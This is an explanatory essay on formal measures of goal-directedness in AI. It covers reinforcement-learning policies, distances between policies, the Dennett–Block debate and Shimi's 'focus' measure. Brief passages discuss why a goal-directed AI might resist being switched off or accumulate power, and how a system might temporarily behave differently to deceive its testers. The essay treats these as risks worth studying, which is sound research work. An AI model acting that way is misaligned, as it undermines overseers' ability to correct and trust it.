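# Measuring goal-directedness by the distance between policies, and why comparing their internals is hard

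## Policies, goals and the two things one can compare

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system pursues some goal, regardless of how well it succeeds. A beginner who loses every game of chess may still be trying to win. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, want to measure goal-directedness because many of their worries are about capable systems that pursue the wrong goal. One natural approach is to measure how far a system is from others that clearly pursue the goal. This distance could be based on how differently the systems act or how differently they work inside, and it matters a great deal which one we try to compute.

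### Markov decision processes

The usual formal setting comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a numerical reward. Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of their standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. An agent, which makes decisions, interacts in discrete steps with an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent receives the current *state* and picks an *action*, and the environment returns a number, the *reward*, along with the next state. A finite *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and the probability of each next state and reward given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on nothing earlier. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state,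 which must include everything about the past that affects the future.

Their recycling robot is a convenient small example. It collects empty cans in an office and runs on a battery with two levels, high and low, which are the two states. On a high battery it can search for cans or wait for people to bring them. On a low battery it can also go home to recharge. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery. If the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3 and returns the battery to high. The textbook leaves the other quantities as letters, so for the calculations here, let a search bring in 2 cans and a wait bring in 1. Let a search on a high battery leave it low half the time, and a search on a low battery end in a rescue half the time.

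The agent's objective is the total reward over the long run, with later rewards counting for less. A reward that comes t steps later is multiplied by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters, and as γ approaches 1 the agent becomes more farsighted. In the robot example, γ = 0.9.

A *policy* is a function from states to probabilities of choosing each action. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a deterministic policy, and the robot has six of these (two options on a high battery times three on a low one). "When the battery is low, recharge nine times in ten and otherwise wait" is part of a stochastic one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) starts from a wider definition, in which a policy may depend on the whole history of states and actions. The robot might, for example, recharge only after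 three searches in a row. The paper then narrows the class to policies that use only the current state and the time, then to those that use only the current state, and finally to those that also always choose the same action in a given state. Policies in the last class are the easiest to store and deploy, whereas a history-dependent policy can require a record of everything that has happened. In all these classes, a policy describes only behaviour and doesn't specify the code that produces it.

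With the numbers above, "search when high, recharge when low" is the best policy. Starting from a high battery, it earns a discounted total of about 13.8, while "search when high, wait when low" earns about 11.8.

Sutton and Barto adopt the reward hypothesis, on which goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. They also count the computation of the reward as part of the environment, even when it physically happens inside a robot's body, because it defines the task and the agent must not be able to change it at will. So an MDP fixes a goal for the task but leaves open whether the system performing the task contains anything that represents that goal. Optimal behaviour also does not determine the reward uniquely, since, as Grand-Clément notes, multiplying all rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

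### Behaviour, program text and algorithm

There are at least three ways to describe the robot's controller. One can give its policy. One can give its program text, or, for a neural network, its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Or one can describe the algorithm that the text or the weights carry out. An *implementation* is the actual program, circuit or network that computes a policy, and many implementations can compute the same one. Here are two for the robot. The first is a lookup table:

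```
table = {"high": "search", "low": "recharge"}

def act(state):
    return table[state]
```

The second contains a model of the office, which lists the possible outcomes of each action with their probabilities and rewards, and it searches through that model three steps ahead:

```
def score(state, action, steps):
    total = 0
    for chance, reward, next_state in outcomes(state, action):
        total += chance * (reward + 0.9 * best(next_state, steps - 1))
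    return total

def best(state, steps):
    if steps == 0:
        return 0
    return max(score(state, a, steps) for a in actions(state))

def act(state):
    return max(actions(state), key=lambda a: score(state, a, 3))
```

When the battery is low, the search gives recharging a score of 3.02, waiting 2.71 and searching for cans 1.86, so the program returns "recharge". When the battery is high, it returns "search", which scores 4.36 against 4.02 for waiting. The two programs therefore have the same policy, though one calculates scores from possible futures and the other looks up the action in a table.

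The difference between two programs' text is a poor guide to the difference between their algorithms or policies. Changing the 3 in the last line to a 2 makes the second program wait when the battery is low (1.90 for waiting against 1.80 for recharging), so a one-character edit produces a new policy. Renaming every variable and function changes most of the text but leaves the algorithm and the policy the same. It therefore helps to distinguish the text from the algorithm, even though both are internal to the system.

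The same distinction between behaviour and mechanism applies to much simpler machines. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* illustrates it with finite automata, abstract machines that step between a fixed number of internal states as they read an input. A non-deterministic automaton can have several possible next steps, while a deterministic one has a single next step. A deterministic automaton can emulate a non-deterministic one. Whether the emulator counts as deterministic depends on whether one classifies it by its mechanism, which is deterministic, or by its behaviour, which is non-deterministic.

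### Distances and divergences

In mathematics a distance function, or *metric*, assigns a number d(x, y) to each pair of objects and has to satisfy a few conditions:

- d(x, x) = 0, and the distance between two different objects is greater than zero.
- d(x, y) = d(y, x), which is symmetry.
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z), the triangle inequality: a detour through y never makes the trip shorter.

For deterministic policies, the simplest metric is the *Hamming distance*, the number of states in which two policies choose different actions. "Search when high, recharge when low" is at distance 1 from "search when high, wait when low" and at distance 2 from "always wait". The Hamming distance gives every state the same weight, including states the system never enters. As Grand-Clément points out, a policy can be optimal from a given starting point and still choose badly in states it never reaches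 from there. Two equally good policies may therefore be far apart in Hamming distance.

A metric on policies becomes a *pseudometric* when one applies it to programs. It is still symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, but the distance between two different programs can be zero, as it is for the table and the search program, which behave identically. That is correct for anyone who cares only about behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the controller plans ahead. A *structural distance*, which would measure how different two implementations are inside, is supposed to keep that information.

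Stochastic policies need a way to compare probabilities, and here many of the useful measures are not metrics at all. *A Unifying Framework for Some Directed Distances in Statistics* (2022) defines a *divergence* as a function of two probability distributions that is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are equal. Symmetry and the triangle inequality are both optional, hence the name "directed distance". The best-known example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For policies P and Q in one state it is

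KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) ),

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is the average, over actions drawn from P, of how much more probable P makes the action than Q does, on a logarithmic scale.

Suppose three policies for the robot wait with probability 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 when the battery is low, and otherwise recharge. With natural logarithms, the divergence from the first policy to the third is 0.51, but from the third to the first it is 0.37, so symmetry fails. The triangle inequality fails too, because the divergences from the first to the second and from the second to the third add up to only about 0.23. Adding the divergences in both directions gives a symmetric measure, but *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that it is still not a metric in general. For these policies, the direct figure becomes 0.88 and the sum through the second policy becomes 0.44, so the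 triangle inequality still fails.

The same paper points to a more awkward limitation, which is that KL(P‖Q) is undefined when P gives some probability to an action that Q rules out, though other papers set it to infinity. A deterministic Q rules out every action but one, so KL has no finite value in any state where P takes another action, even rarely. The best policy for an MDP can be deterministic, as it is for the robot, so this case is not unusual. KL also compares two distributions in a single state, so getting one number for whole policies still requires deciding how to weight the states.

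### What it means to pursue a goal

The alignment literature has no agreed definition of goal-directedness, but most proposals start from prediction. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah (2018) considers two tic-tac-toe players that play identically. One runs minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply, and the other looks up its moves in a table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax player is still optimal, but the table player loses to almost anyone. Shah's intuition is that only the minimax player seems to be trying to win.

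The robot's two controllers also act differently once the rules change. Suppose rescues no longer carry a penalty, and the model inside the search program is updated to match. The search program now looks for cans on a low battery (3.57 against 3.02 for recharging), while the table still sends the robot home. But if the rules count as part of the state, the two controllers never had the same policy and only agreed on the states anyone had tried.

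Based on examples like these, Shah calls a system goal-directed if, for some goal, one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by working out which behaviour best achieves that goal. A search over actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. Shah observes that many humans are goal-directed without having a goal "baked into the brain" from which they compute their actions, and a program that searches for actions beginning with the letter A is not goal-directed in the intended sense. The goal must also be of a suitable kind. Human well-being should count, but "follow this particular policy" should not, because otherwise the lookup table would be pursuing a goal too. Shah says he has no theoretical way of distinguishing suitable goals from unsuitable ones. When a commenter suggested that making the table must have involved goal-directed behaviour, he agreed, and added that such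 a goal need not be inside the AI system.

The new circumstance that alignment researchers care most about is an attempt to switch the system off. A system that is off will not achieve its goal, so if the goal really does predict what the system does, we should expect it to resist. Shah cites the slogan "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." The same reasoning suggests that a system with long-term goals would collect power and resources, which help with nearly any goal. Shah regards such behaviour as a consequence of goal-directedness, not its definition. He also notes that a successful prediction can have two explanations. The system may really be such that the goal predicts its behaviour accurately, or people may know so little about it that "it wants something" is the best model they have. In the second case, extending the model to extreme situations is much less reliable. The argument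 that a slightly wrong goal in a very capable system leads to catastrophe requires the first explanation.

This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's older idea that people are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps predict what it does. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) build a formal measure on this idea, motivated by the role of goal-directedness in many concerns about harm from AI. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) also counts a system as goal-directed if a goal describes it well, but it adds a claim about the system's internals. Such a policy would have to adapt to new circumstances and would likely have to select actions by their consequences.

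One practical use of a measure would be to watch for goals that emerge in a system and might otherwise go unnoticed, which *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) calls a key aim of alignment research. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* warns that systems which pursue preferred states across many contexts can become hard to predict, intervene on and govern. It proposes tests to distinguish systems that only appear to have a goal from those with a mechanism that stores one. In *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, the alignment researcher Adam Shimi writes that he does not know whether a given behaviour is the sort of thing a goal-directed system would do, which makes it harder to understand the risks of such systems and to detect them.

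In *Focus*, a post of 3 June 2020, Shimi (2020) had already proposed scoring a system by the distance between its policy and the policies that training on the goal could produce. Alex Flint replied in the comments that a distance which tracks similarity of behaviour might be very hard to find. Flint argued that flipping the sign of one crucial parameter could turn a network's purposeful behaviour into chaos, and that comparing the source code of arbitrary programs for similar behaviour is equivalent to the halting problem (deciding whether a program ever stops, which no algorithm can do in general). Shimi answered that he meant "policy" as a description of behaviour, so his distances did compare behaviour. But he granted that a similar distance between internal structures would be difficult, "eventually butting against uncomputability".

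## Whether goal-directedness is a matter of behaviour or of internal structure

Shimi's measure, focus, compares only policies, so it gives the recycling robot's lookup table and search program the same score as long as the rules of the task stay fixed. Whether that is a flaw depends on what goal-directedness is. Shimi thinks it is a property of behaviour, while some of his readers think it has to do with how a system works inside. Philosophers had a similar argument about beliefs and intelligence long before, and two papers from 1981 state the opposing views particularly clearly.

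### The intentional stance

The case for behaviour owes most to Dennett. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The *physical stance* uses the system's physical make-up and the laws of physics. It always works in principle but is rarely practical. The *design stance* assumes that the system will do what its designer meant it to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring from the time it is set for, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone fills the clock with liquid helium, we can predict what it will do only from the physical stance.

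The *intentional stance* treats a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, then what it ought to want, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume the system believes all the truths that are relevant to its interests and available from its experience. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards where necessary. For example, without seeing any of a chess computer's code, we can predict that it won't take a knight because it knows it would later lose its rook and doesn't want that.

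Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the predictive strategy predicts reliably and in great quantity is a believer in the fullest sense, not merely something it is useful to treat as one. His position draws on two contrasting common views. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact about which outsiders can only make good guesses. On the other, it is like having style or talent, where the answer depends on the observer's interests. Dennett argues that belief is perfectly objective, but that one can discern it only by adopting the predictive strategy and confirm it only by checking how well the strategy works.

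Attributing beliefs and desires is objective because the patterns it picks out are real. The web page *The intentional stance* reproduces a passage from Dennett's essay in which a Martian charts people's movements in physical terms while an Earthling predicts them from beliefs and desires. The Earthling's success would seem a marvel to anyone who lacked this method, because the physical paths twist and branch in so many ways before they reach the predicted result. Dennett explains that patterns in human affairs persist despite physical disturbances that might as well be random. This is a good reason to define goals by behaviour. If many physical routes lead to the same result, a definition tied to one kind of mechanism will miss what they have in common.

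However, the intentional stance is very permissive. Dennett applies it to thermostats, clams, and even lightning, which an electrician told him "always wants to find the best way to ground". A measure of goal-directedness based on the stance needs some further restriction to separate goal-directed systems from everything else.

### Shimi's argument from prediction

Five days after he proposed focus, Shimi gave his own argument for the behavioural view, which he regarded as close to Dennett's. He began with two questions from Shah's work: whether advanced AI has to be goal-directed, and whether making it less so would make it safer. In both, goal-directedness is used to predict how safe a system is and how competitive it is (roughly, how well it performs against the alternatives). Shimi argued that safety and competitiveness depend only on what the system does, so goal-directedness should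 too.

Shimi used "behaviour" to mean *complete* behaviour, everything the system would do in every environment, including environments it will never be put in. His claim therefore covers only systems whose complete behaviour is the same. It does not cover Shah's two tic-tac-toe players, which play differently when the rules are reversed. For systems it does cover, he said, it makes no difference whether one contains a big lookup table and the other a homunculus, a little person inside who does the thinking.

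Shimi said that nobody could write down the complete behaviour of an interesting system, since doing so might take infinite computation and storage. Researchers usually have the source code or something like it. He therefore used complete behaviour to define goal-directedness and internal structure to compute it. Engineers similarly use a bridge's beams and steel to calculate the load at which it would collapse, though that load is a fact about the bridge's behaviour. Shimi warned against searching a neural network or a C program for the place where the goals are and taking whatever one finds there as the definition, a mistake he admitted to having made.

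The argument needs an additional assumption, which he also stated. Write B for a system's complete behaviour, G for its goal-directedness, and P for its safety and competitiveness. Then:

- P depends only on behaviour, so P = f(B) for some function f.
- Goal-directedness predicts P, so P = h(G) for some function h.
- The function h is *injective*, meaning that different levels of goal-directedness always give different values of P.
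- It follows that one can run h backwards, so G = h⁻¹(f(B)), and G depends only on behaviour.

The argument is valid, but its assumptions are too strong. If h is injective, any two systems that are equally safe and equally competitive must be equally goal-directed, even when they act quite differently. A route planner and a pocket calculator could both be harmless and the best of their kind, yet the route planner seems closer to pursuing a goal.

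The claim that P = h(G) is also doubtful, since it implies that nothing besides G affects safety. One commenter on Shimi's post compared goal-directedness to anger. Knowing that people are angry helps to predict whether they are safe to be around, but two equally angry people can differ in how dangerous they are, perhaps because one is tired and goes to bed instead of starting a fight. Shimi agreed that his argument probably failed, but he kept its conclusion that two systems with the same complete behaviour should get the same score.

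### Goals as causes of behaviour

Another commenter objected to the form of the inference. Suppose that whether a system is "foo" depends on its size and not on how red it is, and that we want to predict foo-ness from another property, "bar". It doesn't follow that bar-ness also depends only on size. That would follow if size caused bar-ness and bar-ness caused foo-ness. But bar-ness might instead be one of the causes of size, in which case it could predict foo-ness while depending on many other things.

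The commenter thought that goals work in this second way. Goal-directedness causes behaviour, and behaviour makes a system safe or dangerous. Different causes can have the same effect. Two kitchens can be equally smoky, one because of a fire and the other because of burnt toast, so whether there is a fire is not a matter of how smoky the room is. Danger can also have causes other than goal-directedness. The commenter compared AI to nuclear weapons, which are dangerous without having goals because they make large, irreversible changes too fast for anyone to stop them. This also counts against injectivity.

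Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) discusses an old answer to the causal part of this objection. Gilbert Ryle had argued that brittleness does not cause a glass to break, because calling a glass brittle only means that it breaks easily. If goal-directedness is like brittleness, it summarises what a system would do, and the goal does not cause the behaviour. If it is like Dennett's virus, the goal does cause the behaviour and the objection stands. So the objection cannot prove the structural view without assuming it. The commenter did not claim that it could, and was open to a behavioural definition but denied that Shimi's argument supported one. Shimi accepted the point and said that he had no conclusive arguments.

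Shimi was less willing to accept the commenter's other complaint, which was about the concept's purpose. Alignment means building AI that does what people want, so the commenter saw human wants as the main reason to study goal-directedness. It is much less clear that human wants should be defined by behaviour. Shimi first answered that his questions were about AI systems. The commenter suggested that he might then need another name for what he was measuring, and Shimi conceded that he had replied too quickly, since many of his examples and intuitions came from humans. He still wanted to do most of the formal work on simpler systems.

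### Pretending to have a goal

Without the original argument, the conclusion needs separate support. Can two systems act alike in every possible situation and still differ in how goal-directed they are?

One commenter argued that goal-directedness, like anger, is a concept about inner states, so a behavioural definition will always leave out something important. The commenter pointed out that anger often makes people fantasise about punching someone, which no one else can observe, and that people can act angry without being angry. Shimi replied that whether this matters depends on what one is trying to predict. If he wants to know whether a person will punch him, and that person would do exactly the same things whether angry or pretending, the difference is irrelevant to the prediction. He granted that people care about some things that are not entirely behavioural, such as a person's well-being,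 but he did not think goal-directedness was one of them.

There is some reason to doubt that goals resemble anger in this respect. Block reviews the "perfect actor" objection to behaviourism, the attempt to define mental states by behaviour. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but have no tendency to show it, and we can just as easily imagine people who feel none and fake it perfectly, so pain behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain. Block observes that only the first half of this argument applies to intelligence. An intelligent machine might act stupid because it believes this is in its interest, but it is hard to see how an unintelligent machine could fake intelligence perfectly. Goal-directedness seems similar. A robot that pretends to want cans in every possible environment, including those where cans are hard to get, has to get them, so it is difficult to say what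 the pretence consists of.

Hiding a goal is easier than faking one. In the comments on *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, a reader asked Shimi about a goal-directed system that temporarily behaves differently to deceive. He answered that the system must eventually act in a goal-directed way to achieve anything. The definition still holds, because complete behaviour includes the situations in which the system would stop deceiving. But this is not much help to anyone who has to test the system before those situations arise. The reader suggested that structural evidence of non-deception would narrow down what the system might do. Shimi agreed, but he was not sure that anyone could detect deception.

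### Block's lookup table

Block defends *psychologism*, the doctrine that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, perfect behaviour is not sufficient for intelligence. Two systems could match in everything they do and everything they would have done in other circumstances, yet one could be fully intelligent and the other not at all. Shimi wants to give such a pair the same score for goal-directedness, whereas Block is writing about intelligence, by which he means something like the possession of thought or reason.

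Block's example is a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. Its programmers list every sensible conversation up to some fixed length. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. Its answers would be sensible whatever the judge typed, but the machine only matches strings. Block concludes that it has no intelligence of its own.

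Block's conclusion allows mechanisms unlike those of humans to count as intelligent. He imagines Martians who talk, trade and publish in journals as humans do, but whose psychology works quite differently, as if their designers had made other engineering choices. Denying that they are intelligent would be "crude human chauvinism". Psychologism only has to rule out some mechanisms. Someone who takes the structural view of goals can likewise accept many ways of pursuing a goal and still exclude the lookup table.

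One reply to Block is that the machine's lack of intelligence does have to do with its linguistic behaviour, like that of a suitor reciting lines that someone else whispers to him. The table would also have to be enormous. If the human can choose among 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, it has to cover 1,000³⁰ = 10⁹⁰ possible sequences, while physicists usually put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰. Even this table would fail at the thirty-first turn. A table would have to be infinite to match a person or a capable AI system in every environment for an unlimited time.

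The commenter who had compared goals to anger made a similar point about AI. The commenter argued that no one could build two generally intelligent systems that always act alike unless both did basically the same thinking. An infinite lookup table would in theory match a system's behaviour without doing the same thinking, but arguments about infinite cases are often misleading when applied to finite systems. The commenter imagined telling a rocket engineer, who uses the ordinary concept of length to check that parts fit, that the concept is inadequate because lengths behave strangely near the speed of light. The engineer can reasonably ignore this. Similarly, the commenter argued, people are so unlikely to encounter two AI systems that behave identically but have different goals that the possibility should not shape the concept of a goal.

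This reply weakens Shimi's main test case, but it equally weakens Block's as a guide to real systems. If capable systems with the same complete behaviour always do roughly the same thinking, a behavioural definition and a structural one will agree about all of them. The definitions could still disagree about small systems such as the robot's controllers, whose behaviour can be stored in a small table. The robot's table needs only two entries, although it would need more for every change of rules it had to handle.

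### What internal knowledge adds

The case for looking inside a system is much stronger in practice, because nobody has a complete record of its behaviour. The same commenter's example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The full program searches through many possible continuations of the game and picks moves that do well in many of them. One of its parts, the value network, estimates how good a position is. That network can play very good Go by itself, but it does not search through possible games. An observer would have trouble telling from the moves alone that the two choose moves in different ways, but knowing this is very useful for predicting what each will do in positions that no one has seen it play.

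AlphaGo and its value network are not a counterexample to Shimi's claim, because their complete behaviour differs and he can therefore score them differently. They would choose different moves in some positions, since otherwise the search would add nothing. He had also accepted from the start that examining internal structure is the practical way to find out how a system will behave. The example is better evidence that "internal structure" needs a clearer meaning. Shimi was using the term for source code and physical brain states, and he suspected that the commenter meant the beliefs and desires an observer attributes to a system. The commenter meant the algorithm, which lies between the two.

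Information about training can help in the same way. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah mentions OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2. Someone who knows only that it tries to win will expect it to cope with whatever opponents do. Knowing that it learned by playing against itself, one can predict that it has never met certain tactics, such as standing still to turn invisible, and probably won't handle them well. The intentional stance gives a worse prediction here because the system is less competent in some situations than in others, which an observer could not learn from its record against familiar tactics.

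### A goal and a process that pursues it

Defining goal-directedness by structure requires specifying which structure. Mark Xu's *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* proposes one. Roughly, a system is *mechanistically goal-directed* if one can separate it into a goal and an optimisation process that pursues the goal. Describing the system in terms of goals should help to predict its internal mechanism, just as in the behavioural case it should help to predict its actions. The part that holds the goal should be fairly compact, and the optimisation process should be able to achieve the goal in a broad range of environments.

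The robot's search program fits Xu's definition well. The rewards in its model are the goal, and the functions that add up and compare scores are the process. If someone edits the model so that waiting brings in three cans instead of one, and changes nothing else, the program will wait at both battery levels. The lookup table has no reward to edit, so changing its behaviour means rewriting its entries one by one. Intervening on a suspected goal and observing what happens is therefore a natural test of Xu's definition. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* also bases its tests on interventions.

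Xu leaves far-sightedness out of the definition, though behavioural accounts often include it. Far-sighted and short-sighted agents can differ mechanistically by only a single discount parameter. Changing the discount factor in the robot's program from 0.9 to 0 makes it wait on a low battery, because waiting then scores 1, recharging 0 and searching −0.5. The program keeps the same goal and search procedure but gives no weight to what happens after the next step. Xu regards far-sighted agents as more dangerous, but not as more goal-directed.

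A weakness of the definition is that some systems may pursue goals without dividing neatly into these two parts, as Shah had observed about humans. If people have no separate component that stores what they want, Xu's definition either excludes them or needs a looser idea of separation, which would make it harder to exclude other systems.

Xu conjectures that systems with goal-directed behaviour will also have goal-directed mechanisms, at least when the goals are complicated enough and the environments diverse enough. A big collection of rules of thumb might solve a few mazes, but it would have trouble solving every maze. Xu asks how much "cached optimization" such heuristics can hold, which is an open question. If they can hold a lot, a system could look strongly goal-directed across a wide range of tests without containing anything that Xu would call a goal.

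Shimi broadly agreed with the conjectures, given enough competence and generalisation, but not with Xu's account of why behaviour can mislead. Xu had written that a maze solver could behave the same way whether it used good heuristics or a systematic search. Shimi replied that two such solvers would behave the same way only in the mazes someone had tried, not in all situations. If two mechanisms did behave the same way in every situation, he considered the difference between them irrelevant.

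### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides agree on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Shimi accepts that one has to look inside a system, and *Redux* explicitly denies that he is a behaviourist who wants to avoid attributing beliefs and desires to systems. After further discussion, he came to think that the commenter who used the AlphaGo example accepts that behaviour is what matters in the end. Both sides know that a limited set of observations can mislead.

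The behavioural and structural views still disagree about systems that behave identically in every situation but have different internals. This disagreement is about the concept of goal-directedness, and it may never affect a measurement except on lookup tables and other toy programs. It matters more for purposes other than prediction. Someone who wants to know what humans want, or whether a system has a welfare of its own, cannot assume that behaviour is enough to answer the question.

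A more consequential disagreement is whether anyone can specify the relevant behaviour without describing the thinking behind it. The commenter doubted it, because people are much better at reasoning about systems that have intentions than at sorting behaviour into abstract categories, and saw little hope of formalising goal-directedness even in humans. Shimi agreed that a complete formalisation was probably out of reach, but hoped for a partial one with several components. Some might be yes-or-no properties, and others, like focus, might have a scale. He acknowledged that most complex properties of a system have been harder to compute from behaviour alone.

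*Redux* says that the main way it could be wrong is if the range of things that goal-directed systems do is impossible, or too difficult, to formalise. In that case, it says, researchers should turn to other approaches. But it finds no convincing argument that formalising this range is impossible, and it points out that a purely structural definition would also restrict how a system can behave, so work on behaviour would be useful either way.

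*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* finds technical and conceptual problems both in estimating goals from behaviour and in looking for them in a model's internal states, and concludes that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. This directly challenges Dennett, who thought that patterns visible only from a particular stance could still be objective. It also challenges Xu, who defines goal-directedness by a goal in the mechanism itself.

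None of these arguments can show in advance whether a useful behavioural measure exists. Shimi planned to "try to do it and see if I fail".

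## Focus: the distance from a policy to those trained on a goal

Shimi had already tried to build such a measure, called *focus*, which is meant to capture how much a system is trying to accomplish a goal.

### Trying to win and winning

AlphaGo would consistently lose at Go to AlphaZero, DeepMind's later and strictly better program. Shimi sees no reason to conclude from this that AlphaGo has stopped playing to win. Yet people who model AlphaGo as wanting to win often predict that it will win.

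This rules out any definition that counts only optimal policies as goal-directed. Shah pointed out in a newsletter summary of the post that AlphaGo would fail such a definition just because another program beats it.

Competence still matters a little. Shimi conceded that if someone plays badly enough, it becomes debatable whether they are trying to win. A commenter called Pattern thought the missing factor might be knowledge. If a program cannot learn the rules of a game, knowing that it wants to win lets us predict only that it will keep playing.

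Another commenter, xuan, described a way to separate effort from ability. In xuan's work, the agent is modeled as searching for a plan with a limited budget, using a rule of thumb to estimate how promising each intermediate state is. The quality of the rule and the length of the search can vary independently. The method infers the agent's goal from its actions, even when its plan fails. Focus instead allows for incompetence by comparing the system with learners at different stages of training, without modeling the system's thinking.

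### The four steps

Shimi's recipe takes a system's policy and a goal, which he represents as a set of states.

1. Turn the goal into a reward of 1 in the states that belong to it and 0 in all other states.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning on this reward can produce. Call this collection the *reference set*. It includes the policies a learner has partway through training as well as the optimal ones.
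3. Choose a distance between policies. Shimi suggests the Hamming distance for deterministic policies and something based on the KL divergence for stochastic ones.
4. Measure how far the system's policy is from the reference set. Focus is inversely proportional to that distance.

A bad player can score well because step 2 includes half-trained policies in the reference set. Shimi stipulates that every policy in that set has maximal focus on the goal, so a clumsy policy from early in training scores as high as an optimal one.

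The distance from a policy to a set is normally the distance to the nearest member, so adding policies to the reference set can only shrink the distance and raise the focus. If the set grows to include every policy, every distance is zero and the measure is useless. The calculations below avoid this by using a single optimal policy as the reference set, so the distances they give are upper bounds on the distances to any larger set that includes that policy.

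Step 4 is also slightly imprecise. Shimi says the distance captures the proportion of the system's actions that are consistent with aiming at the goal. If d is the fraction of states in which two policies disagree, that proportion is 1 − d, while a focus inversely proportional to d is something like 1/d. Both formulas rank policies in the same order, and only the order matters here.

### Campolo's corridor

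Michele Campolo, who had given Shimi feedback on the idea, posted an example that tests the choice of distance. A system starts at s1 in a corridor of 100 states, s1 to s100. In every state it can go forward to the next state or back to s1. Campolo didn't say what happens at the far end, so this report assumes that going forward at s100 leaves the system there.

If the goal is {s10}, the best policy goes forward to s10 and then goes back to s1. If someone puts the system past s10, it also goes back, because that is the only way to reach s10. This policy, the s10 policy, repeats a loop of ten steps and earns an average of 1/10 per step. The s11 policy, which is best for the goal {s11}, goes one state further before turning back and earns an average of 1/11 per step.

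These two policies differ only in s10, so their Hamming distance, as a fraction of all states, is 0.01. Yet the s10 policy never enters s11, so it earns no reward when s11 is the goal. In a corridor of 1,000 states the distance would be 0.001, and Campolo expected it to approach zero as the corridor grows.

Two policies can also be far apart and earn the same reward. Suppose we change the s10 policy's action to "forward" in all 90 states beyond s10. The altered policy is at distance 0.90 from the original, but a system that starts at s1 still turns back at s10 and never reaches the changed states, so it still earns 1/10 per step. If focus is 1/d, the s10 policy scores 100 on a goal it never reaches, while the altered policy scores 1.1 on a goal it achieves as often as possible.

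Focus isn't supposed to measure success, so the missing reward doesn't prove that the score of 100 is wrong. But the s10 policy doesn't look like a clumsy attempt to reach s11, because once in every loop it comes within one step of s11 and turns back. Anyone who predicted its behaviour from the goal {s11} would be wrong about that step, which is the only one where the prediction matters.

Campolo thought the result might not be a problem, since it could just mean that the two goals are similar. Shimi suggested that we might not be able to tell the two goals apart by behaviour. He assumed that the distance vanishes because the system sees the crucial state proportionally less often as the corridor grows. The crucial state does become a smaller share of the list of states, but the system doesn't spend a smaller share of its time there. However long the corridor is, the s10 policy enters s10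 on every tenth step, and an observer can tell the two policies apart after ten actions.

The altered policy is harder to judge. If someone places the system at s50, the s10 policy takes it back to s1 and into its loop, while the altered policy takes it to s100, where it stays. Shimi's definition of complete behaviour includes such situations, so a low score for the altered policy is defensible. But the Hamming distance would give it the same low score whether the system might plausibly end up in the 90 changed states or could never reach them.

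### Ways of comparing two policies

A distance between policies combines two choices. One is how to compare the action probabilities within a single state, and the other is how much weight each state gets. (In reinforcement learning the phrase "behavioural metric" usually refers to something else, a measure of how similar two *states* are in their rewards and transitions, as in *PAMD* (2026).)

Within a state, the simplest comparison for stochastic policies is the *total variation distance*,

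TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|,

where the sum runs over the actions a. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies assign to any set of actions. It is a true metric and lies between 0 and 1. For deterministic policies it is 0 if they agree and 1 if they don't, so its average over all states is the Hamming distance as a fraction.

The KL divergence that Shimi mentions is less convenient because it depends on direction, which Shimi didn't specify. Suppose a system follows the deterministic optimal policy 99 times out of 100 and otherwise takes a wrong action. The total variation distance in each state is 0.01. The KL divergence from the optimal policy to the system's is also about 0.01, but in the other direction it is infinite, so the system would have no focus at all by that measure.

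The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids this. It compares each policy with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M).

M gives some probability to every action that either policy takes, so the result is always finite. It is also symmetric and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69. For the system that slips once in a hundred steps, the result is about 0.0035.

For the weights, the usual alternative to counting all states equally is to count them by how often a policy visits them. With a discount factor γ, the *visit weight* of a state s under the policy π is

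d^π(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s),

where the sum runs over all time steps t. The factor 1 − γ makes the weights add up to 1. Without discounting, one can use the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state, which is simpler for the corridor. Under the s10 policy, states s1 to s10 each have weight 1/10 and the rest have none.

One can also compare how often each policy produces each state–action pair, instead of comparing the policies' probabilities. The s10 policy spends a tenth of its time on each of ten pairs, and the s11 policy spends an eleventh of its time on each of eleven. Nine of the pairs are the same, so the total variation distance between the two distributions is 2/11.

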